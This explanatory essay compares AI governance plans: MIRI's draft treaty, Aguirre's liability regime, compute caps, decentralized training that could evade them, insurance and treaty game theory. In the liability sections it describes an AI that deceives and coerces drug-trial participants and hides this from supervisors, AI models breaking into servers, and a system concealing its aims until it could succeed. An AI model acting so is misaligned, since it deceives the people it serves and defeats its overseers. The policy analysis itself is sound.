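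Aguirre expects objections about privacy and admits that his scheme looks rather like nationalising computing power. He replies that it would directly affect only a few large companies, and that chips could report how much they compute without revealing data or models. Publishing the reporting software would let outsiders confirm this. Reassuring people about metered use would be harder, because its purpose is to make it possible to withhold permission.

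Hoefer's remaining complaint is that the rules would burden honest companies while smugglers evaded them. MIRI's treaty would burden honest companies much more than location tracking would, since it would require permanent monitoring and require many chips to be moved or switched off. It would also be harder to evade, because every large cluster outside a declared site would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

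MIRI's treaty starts with inspectors instead of controls inside the chip, mainly because chip owners could tamper with those controls. Owners keep the chips in their own buildings and could probably use security flaws in current chips to bypass remote monitoring. Inspectors might miss things too, but they can see whether someone has added a cable or opened a server, and they can insist that the owner turn the server off.

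## Training spread over many sites and chips outside control

MIRI's treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because each is too small to train a dangerous model by itself. But new training methods let separate clusters train the same model over the internet. Chips are also getting cheaper, and some are already in places where inspectors would struggle to find them.

### Why large runs have needed chips in one place

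Chips training the same model normally have to share their adjustments to its weights after every step, which can be several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for the data exchanges needed to train a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed, each exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years. This is why large runs have needed chips that are close together or joined by very fast cables.

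*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways in which training is spreading beyond single sites. Big companies may link several data centres, and communities of smaller owners can pool their chips over the internet. Linked data centres are less of a problem for a treaty. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but each site would be enormous and easy to find. Pooled chips are harder to regulate because no single site has to be large.

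### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, dates from 2023. It reduces traffic by making the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes.
4. All the sites apply the average change to the original weights and start again from the result.

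In simplified form:

new weights = old weights + a × (average change across sites)

Here *a* sets how far the shared model moves each time. If the sites take 500 steps between exchanges, they communicate 500 times less often, and DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss in quality. The first models they tested had only 60 to 400 million parameters, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). Later versions of DiLoCo also compress what the sites send, or let the sites keep training during an exchange.

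The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre.

Other measurements of the loss vary. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that, in a test with 16 copies on slow connections, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 20.0, compared with 17.2 for copies that synchronised at every step. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports almost no loss with eight groups of chips. Its five-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training. The method matched ordinary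 training at up to nine billion parameters, and the paper reports that the comparison gets more favourable as models grow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version trained across four American regions.

Google's main aim was reliability. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole run, but with DiLoCo the other groups of chips keep training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the new method kept 88% of the computing time useful, compared with 58% for the standard one. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to keep improving these methods, even if they aren't trying to avoid regulation.

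### What people have trained so far

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run. Another start-up, Macrocosmos, announced Orion-100B in June 2026.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
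| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants on average, each with at least 8 B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | At most 4 × 10^22 per month | 48 A100s in five US data centres | About 65% of normal training speed |

The speeds in the table don't account for any loss of quality, though Covenant-72B seems to have lost little. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after conventional training on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B was well behind the best models of its own time.

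Parameter counts can make these projects look more advanced than they are. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the company's 40-billion-parameter Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever, but Lidin and colleagues measured the model's MMLU score at 24.2%, about the same as random guessing. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* makes the same claim about Orion-100B, although 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. Orion's 48 older chips have about as much computing power as 15 H100s, so they would have been under MIRI's limit even if they had all been in one room.

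Post-training may be easier to spread out. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for reinforcement learning and other machines to adjust the weights. The first group did four times as much computation as the second. It could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections mattered less.

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, but that was still almost half of MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and 48 times the level at which a run would need approval. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. It used the biggest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network to judge how long this growth could last, and concluded that internet runs might eventually use 50 to 5,000 times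 as much compute as they did in 2025. It doesn't expect them to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

Epoch AI's range is fairly favorable for Aguirre's plan, since only the top of it exceeds his cap. It is much worse for MIRI's plan, because even the bottom is more than 20 times MIRI's cap.

All of these projects were public, however. Covenant-72B openly recruited at least 70 participants, and a government could have ordered them to stop. Each participant's eight B200s had the computing power of about 18 H100s, so MIRI's treaty would have required registering them. The projects show that training over the internet works, but not that a large group could do it secretly.

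### What clusters below the limit could do

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic than the full-speed figures given earlier, perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. One such cluster therefore poses little threat to the cap on training new models, but it would reach the treaty's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in about six months.

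Ten clusters could together perform 10^24 FLOP of training in six months if splitting the work across sites wasted no compute. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that each eightfold increase in sites divides useful compute by 1.5, in which case the same run would need about 17 clusters. MIRI's draft would count all 17 as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have no register of the sites to start from.

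Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a detailed simulation: a 16-chip limit based only on computing power wouldn't reliably prevent training above the cap. Rahman works at MIRI, which supports the treaty he is criticizing. His numbers are uncertain because he extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models. Costs also rise steeply with scale, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need billions of dollars of hardware, which a private group would struggle to buy unnoticed.

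Six months may be too short a period to plan for. Developers normally avoid very long runs because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake them. Rahman uses this formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

All three are continuous yearly rates. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three, T would be about two years, and reaching 10^24 would take only about three clusters. A treaty that slowed AI would therefore also make slow, small-scale cheating more worthwhile.

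No practical chip limit would be safe by itself. To force a group to use 1,000 sites for a six-month run of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to set the limit at about 0.6 of an H100 per site. A limit this low would cover individual chips, including many that aren't used to train large models.

### Chips that escape the count

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Suppose smugglers had diverted one in a thousand of these before a treaty began. If one organisation controlled all the smuggled chips and spread them over groups of 16, it could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, even after losing almost three-quarters of their useful compute to distribution. Training GPT-4 took slightly less than that. Smuggled chips would probably belong to many competing owners, but the example shows why a register that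 finds 99.9% of chips may still not be good enough.

China also makes its own AI chips. One Huawei system combines 384 of them and has about as much computing power as 230 H100s. If China joined the treaty, inspectors would monitor its factories, but they would still have to find the chips it had already made. Other countries might later learn to produce AI chips too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists two open research questions: how long this would take, and which computers governments would need to monitor after a halt.

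Consumer graphics cards are the hardest to count because people buy them to play games. They usually have too little memory for a large model, but some new methods split the model across machines. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that in June the start-up Pluralis used thousands of different chips, including gaming cards, to train an eight-billion-parameter model, which is still small.

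Volunteers could in principle supply much more computing power. At its peak, Folding@home, which used people's spare computing power to study proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But a project with that many volunteers would be impossible to keep secret, and most of them would presumably leave once taking part became a crime.

### How a fixed limit ages

Computing power per dollar grows about 1.37-fold a year, according to figures Rahman cites. The table shows what would happen to a 16-chip limit if this continued and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling. It starts from a price of $500,000 and assumes the chips run at 40% of full speed.

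| Years after the limit is set | Price of 16 H100-equivalents | Six-month run, in FLOP at starting efficiency | Limit needed to keep effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | 10^23 | 16 |
| 1 | $365,000 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 |
| 2 | $266,000 | 9 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 3 | $194,000 | 3 × 10^24 | Less than 1 |
| 5 | $104,000 | 2 × 10^25 | Less than 0.1 |

After five years, someone with about $100,000 could legally own enough chips to train a model like GPT-4 in six months. The training would still need approval because it would take about 10^23 FLOP, but inspectors wouldn't be monitoring the chips.

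### How much time the replies would buy

MIRI's proposed ban on research into ways around the treaty's controls comes late for distributed training. DiLoCo has been public since 2023, Google has described an improved version in detail, and anyone can download Covenant-72B. A ban could slow further improvements, but the published methods are probably already good enough to threaten a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

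A ban on research into better algorithms would delay this further. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would take about two years before a six-month run on 16 H100s could match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. Rahman, after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, assumes that efficiency would still grow by 50% a year under the treaty, in which case it would take nearly six years. If growth fell to the 12% a year implied by Scher's more hopeful guess about research effort, it would take about 20 years.

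Halving the chip limit to eight would more than double the number of sites needed for the six-month run, from about 17 to about 41. It would offset only eight months of progress if growth is threefold a year, but 20 months at 50% a year and six years at 12%. Lower limits are therefore useful mainly alongside a research ban.

Rahman would also limit each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the usual form of DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size, as Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* explains. Rahman estimates that the rule would require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Orion-100B's developers avoided having to fit the whole model at each site by splitting it between machines, so the rule wouldn't be an absolute barrier, though splitting a model has its own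 drawbacks. The rule wouldn't affect ordinary research workstations, so governments would lose little by adopting it.

He rates the main countermeasures like this:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

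He rejects limits on internet speeds, which would burden everyone and do little against a state.

Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, because more people know about the project. Suppose each site employs three people, and each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 40% with 17 sites and 71% with 41. These methods make a long project riskier, though they don't delay it by a fixed number of years. Rahman expects them to work much less well against a government, which can choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. In that case, the treaty would depend heavily on foreign intelligence services.

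Acting early would help with almost all of these problems. Many existing chips can't be given reliable location controls, so every year of delay adds chips that inspectors will have to find by other means for as long as the chips work. But early action can't make already published training methods secret again.

Scher and colleagues also consider the much harsher option of decommissioning existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that later wanted to break the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. This would cause the longest delay of any response discussed here, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. The team chose to keep the chips because it hopes strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the treaty, will be enough.

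## Strict and personal liability for developers

Chip controls and new regulators would take years to set up. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes making the developers of the most dangerous AI pay for whatever harm it causes, which a legislature could do much sooner.

AI companies are already liable for some harm under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. But the injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care. Aguirre thinks this would be hard to prove for advanced AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and several companies may have contributed to one product. He also expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to the companies.

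### What Aguirre would change

Under his proposal, legislation would classify creating or operating highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. American law uses this term for uncommon activities that can cause great harm even when people are careful. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. These activities carry strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, so if the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner has to pay however careful he was.

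Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves. If a developer and the cloud company hosting its model were both responsible for $90 million of harm and the developer went bankrupt, the victims could collect the whole $90 million from the cloud company. This gives the cloud company a good reason to check what it hosts. Ordinary users of the AI wouldn't be liable under these rules.

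Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also issue injunctions to stop a company from training or running a system that endangers the public.

A developer would return to ordinary fault-based liability if its system qualified for any of five exemptions, called safe harbours:

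- Small: the system stays below compute thresholds at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, so no higher than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running.
- Weak: it performs below the level of human experts at its intended tasks.
- Narrow: it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- Passive: it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
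- Safe: the developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

To claim the first exemption, a developer only needs credible estimates of its compute. The others require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. Those agencies or auditors have to exist first, so the regime would take longer to set up than it sounds. Aguirre answers that lawmakers can immediately clarify who is liable and let the detailed standards develop later.

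### Three products

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. It is small, narrow and passive, so it easily qualifies for exemption from strict liability. If someone used its predictions to make a poison, the victims would have to prove that the developer was negligent.

A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and very capable but still qualify as passive. The condition about modest modification is harder to meet. Customers can connect a good chatbot to a web browser and let it work for hours, so the developer of a leading model in 2026 might struggle to show that its model would stay passive. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to have little ability to plan.

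The developer of an agent that runs a company's software projects for days without supervision would face strict liability, unless the agent was small or demonstrably safe. The exemption for small systems could be a serious loophole. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is the highest threshold Aguirre would allow. As algorithms improve, developers could build much stronger agents that stay below that level and are therefore exempt. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, as they would with a compute cap.

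Strict liability could steer a company away from building an autonomous agent. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can sell either a passive assistant or an autonomous agent. The agent would earn $1 billion more a year, but has a 5% chance each year of causing $40 billion of harm, which averages $2 billion a year. Under a negligence rule, a company that had taken reasonable care would keep the extra $1 billion and leave the victims with the losses. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay an average of $2 billion a year in damages to earn the extra $1 billion, so it would sell the assistant.

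The law wouldn't forbid the agent. If the company reduced the risk to 1%, the average harm would fall to $400 million and the agent would be worth selling. Aguirre hopes most companies will respond by not building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

### Harm too large to pay for

Now suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The average harm is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own average loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm.

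Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Weil writes in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to limit the damage beyond that point.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three levels of safety measures. The last two columns show the cost of the measures plus the average loss.

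| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to developer under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are much better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better in this case, because a developer that took more care might persuade a jury that it wasn't at fault and so keep its $5 billion. That could well lead it to adopt the advanced measures. But no rule that puts only the developer's assets at risk would make the comprehensive measures worth buying, because they cost $200 million and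 a developer that did nothing would lose only $100 million on average.

Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation isn't feasible. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. A threat to sue after extinction also gives developers no reason for caution beyond their own wish to stay alive. To discourage companies from taking such risks, the law has to make them pay before any harm occurs.

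### Compulsory insurance

An insurer charges for a risk every year, whether or not the disaster happens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law would have to require this insurance because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies behave this way and that compulsory insurance can help.

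*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that the amount of insurance developers must carry should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself couldn't deploy the model. Insurers would then largely decide which models could be deployed, as a licensing body would.

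But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. If the law required $1 trillion of cover for the agent with a 0.1% risk, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year. That is ten times what the company would otherwise expect to lose, but only a tenth of the average harm. The insurer would also have to estimate the 0.1% with no past catastrophes to learn from.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system like the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance. The cap makes the risk insurable. Unlike Aguirre's joint and several rule, the proposal would make only the developer liable, to reduce lawsuits and keep premiums down. Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily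 capable AI. He wants developers to bear the risk above the cap too.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks private insurers can't cover, and charge developers according to their risk. The government would have a financial reason to get the price right, since it would have to pay for a disaster. But the paper notes that this reason disappears for existential risks, because governments couldn't be made to pay for those either.

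### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other remedy is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Courts sometimes order punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation meant to punish or deter. He would have courts award them when an AI causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

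An award of $2 billion covers the full risk only if every such use of an AI leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion for the developer to pay $2 billion on average. The $100 billion company's agent carries a risk worth $10 billion. If a tenth of such deployments lead to near misses, the award has to be $100 billion, which is everything the company has. If near misses are any rarer, the company is judgment-proof again and the remedy fails. Near misses therefore have to be at least a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe, because the $10 trillion harm is a hundred times the company's $100 billion.

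Weil agrees that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that some failures come to light before a catastrophe, but a system that can hide its aims until it could succeed might give no warning. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would base awards partly on how closely the near misses and the catastrophe are linked, so that companies gained most from precautions that reduced both.

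American law makes such awards difficult. A plaintiff normally has to prove malice or recklessness, and courts worry about due process when punitive damages are a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it can't override the constitutional right to due process through ordinary legislation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* adds that a jury's estimate of a catastrophe that didn't happen would give developers a very noisy signal about what to fix.

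### Holding executives personally liable

Executives have less money than their companies, so making them pay would cover little of a $10 trillion harm. Prison is a stronger threat because it doesn't depend on their wealth. But the personal penalties Aguirre proposes apply only to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so prosecutors would have to prove fault, which strict liability is meant to make unnecessary.

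Personal liability could also make executives reluctant to find out about dangers, because an executive who releases a model despite worrying test results is easier to convict than one who never asked for the test. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits already discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks, which is one reason he wants regulators to check systems in advance.

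Injunctions avoid some of these problems, because a judge can stop a project before it does harm and doesn't need to know what the company is worth. But someone outside the company still has to learn about the project in time.

### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their AI does but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a medical chatbot might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a patient might die. If the developer had to pay every time, it might make the chatbot refuse to discuss symptoms, even though the chatbot helped many more patients than it harmed. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about symptoms. A subsidy for particular kinds of answers could, but he thinks that legislatures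 are unlikely to pass one and that administering it would take a lot of expertise.

Aguirre's regime would avoid some of this, because a chatbot that only advised doctors could qualify as passive. The objection is stronger for autonomous agents, which could also do a great deal of good, though Aguirre thinks the world can do without the most capable of them for now.

Weil also argues that negligence law can't deal with a company that took every known precaution and then released a system nobody knows how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He would also let juries infer negligence when an AI behaves in an obviously unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.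 With these changes, negligence would come fairly close to strict liability in the worst cases.

### Liability law in late 2026

American courts probably wouldn't declare advanced AI abnormally dangerous on their own. Ramakrishnan points out that they have generally applied the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes activities in common usage, and building powerful models becomes more common each year. Aguirre's plan avoids both obstacles by relying on legislation.

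The first big group of American lawsuits concerns chatbots. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed it to market over the objections of safety researchers. Aguirre's regime might not change such cases, because a chatbot that only talks could count as passive. According to Ramakrishnan, state and federal legislatures have begun to consider and pass AI liability laws, mostly aimed at harms like these. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would allow product liability claims against AI developers.

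The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but the EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive that covers software. The new directive treats AI developers as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024) and makes them liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that older products stay under the previous rules until they undergo a substantial modification or update, which could happen quickly to AI models that companies update often.

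The directive covers many more products than Aguirre's regime, because it has no exemption for weak or narrow AI. But a claimant has to show that the product was defective, which the victim of an abnormally dangerous activity doesn't have to do. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, which Baker McKenzie (2025) lists as injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. A developer whose unreleased model broke into another company's servers during a test would therefore probably owe that company nothing under the directive.

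## International bodies and the states that would have to join

Liability law, like licensing, stops at a country's borders. A developer can move abroad to escape strict rules, and a government that imposes them has to worry about rivals that don't. All three plans therefore create international bodies, but distribute power differently.

### Who would decide

MIRI's draft treaty puts an Executive Council in charge of setting policy, adopting the budget and approving challenge inspections. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either can block a decision. It can invite other countries to join its debates and can share sensitive information with them, but Council members make the decisions and fund the regular budget.

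The Coalition Technical Body sits below the Council. The Council appoints its Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them early. The body's divisions track chips, check how those chips are used, classify research and collect reports from national intelligence services. It can propose new limits, but either Council member can veto them. The clause requiring it to share everything it learns covers only the American and Chinese governments.

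The technical body has no enforcement arm. Each government enforces the rules at home, and members deal with outsiders themselves. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects which countries lead in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to consent. They expect that other powerful countries may join the Council, and leave negotiators to decide which ones.

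Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

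ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would combine an international commission, which checks that countries keep to the limits, with a joint laboratory called GUARD. GUARD would share safe results with member states, giving countries a reason to join despite what they would have to give up. Countries could also compete for control of the laboratory, because if it stayed well ahead of everyone else, whoever controlled its staff and computers would control the most powerful AI in the world.

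Aguirre's agency could raise or lower the limits on computation, and member states would make those limits law. If the agency's voting rule required every member to agree to a change, one country could keep a limit in place while better algorithms made it useless. A majority could act faster, but a large country might leave the agreement after losing a vote.

### Why a country might race anyway

MIRI expects a pause by the US alone to gain only about six months, and an unenforced pause by the US and China to gain perhaps a couple of years. These bodies therefore need both countries to join, and then every other state.

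A simple game shows what the US and China each have to weigh. Suppose each country can halt or race, and score the outcomes like this:

- If nobody builds superintelligence, both countries score 0.
- If one country builds a superintelligence and controls it, that country scores 40 and the other scores −40.
- If a superintelligence escapes control, both countries score −100.

Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 10%. A country that races alone scores 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 on average. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out. Each country then scores −0.1 × 100 = −10 on average because of the risk of losing control.

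| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | US 0, China 0 | US −46, China 26 |
| **US races** | US 26, China −46 | US −10, China −10 |

The US and China each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score −10, although both would score 0 if they both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to halt doesn't solve it, because each country does better by breaking its promise.

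Verification changes the calculation. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors discover a secret project before it succeeds. If other countries then stop the project and impose penalties worth 20 points, the average score from cheating is:

26(1 − d) − 20d = 26 − 46d

This is below zero when *d* is above 57%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss a lot of it. But the result depends heavily on what happens after a discovery:

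| Response to a discovery | Cheater's score once discovered | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Others stop the project and impose penalties | −20 | 57% |
| The other country starts racing and has an even chance of winning | −10 | 72% |
| Others stop the project but impose no penalty | 0 | 100% |
| The other country starts racing, but the cheater still has a 75% chance of winning | 8 | No chance is high enough |

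In the last case, a state benefits from cheating even if it is certain to be caught, because the head start is worth more than the risk. Verification therefore prevents a race only if it gives early warning and someone is willing to act on it.

Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If the chance of losing control is above 29%, a country that races alone scores below zero even if nobody ever finds out, so its only reason to race is fear that the other country will. If the chance is 50%, a country does better by halting as long as it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to halt too. Inspectors then mainly have to reassure each country that the other is halting.

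Scher and colleagues are describing this kind of game when they call the incentive to cheat "illusory". They are right about governments that share their view of the danger, but with these scores and a 10% risk, the incentive is real. The scores are debatable, since they make extinction only two and a half times as bad as losing to a rival. If a government thought extinction was 25 times as bad, it would have no reason to race alone at any risk above about 4%. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

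### Countries that stay out

The game leaves out every other country. MIRI's draft would attract them mainly by controlling access to chips. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and might also receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Non-members would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the US and China to bring in nearly every country. This is plausible for countries that import all their chips, but less so for a country that already has a large stock of them and trusts neither the US nor China.

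If a country outside the treaty worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. This wording could cover cyberattacks and military strikes. Every member would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against such projects. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and say countries must treat it that way.

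Members might carry out a threat to attack a data centre in a weak country, but attacking one in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that the attack was meant to be an alternative to. Leaders would want to be very sure before attacking, but they would have the least evidence about non-members, where no inspectors work. They could easily attack a harmless site or wait too long to attack a dangerous one.

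MIRI's draft includes a dispute process to limit such mistakes and to handle complaints that a country has misused its right to take "Protective Actions". The process has little power over China and the United States, the two countries that run the treaty. If either cheated, no international body could force it to stop, and the other would have to choose between racing and a direct confrontation.

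### What older treaties suggest

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the closest model for MIRI's bargain. Most of its 191 parties have agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and they can use nuclear power as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect it. MIRI proposes a similar exchange for AI chips. Its proposal is fairer in one respect, because nobody could build superintelligence under its treaty, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

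The IAEA has also used intelligence from its member states. They gave it satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence about North Korea's plutonium led it to demand a special inspection. The technical body MIRI proposes would rely on governments in the same way.

The parallel is weaker on failure. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Most people would still call the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear powers low. Scher and colleagues accept no failures, so they need a treaty that works better than the one they are copying. They also say their Executive Council emulates the board that oversees nuclear inspections. But that board has 35 members, none with a veto, while their council has two members with a veto each, which makes it look more like the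 UN Security Council.

MIRI takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the rule for approving them. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours, whereas MIRI's draft requires both the US and China to approve it. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country and lets the inspected country reject individual inspectors. The convention's rule would work much better against cheating by the US or China, though it might make either less willing to sign.

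The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. The US would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

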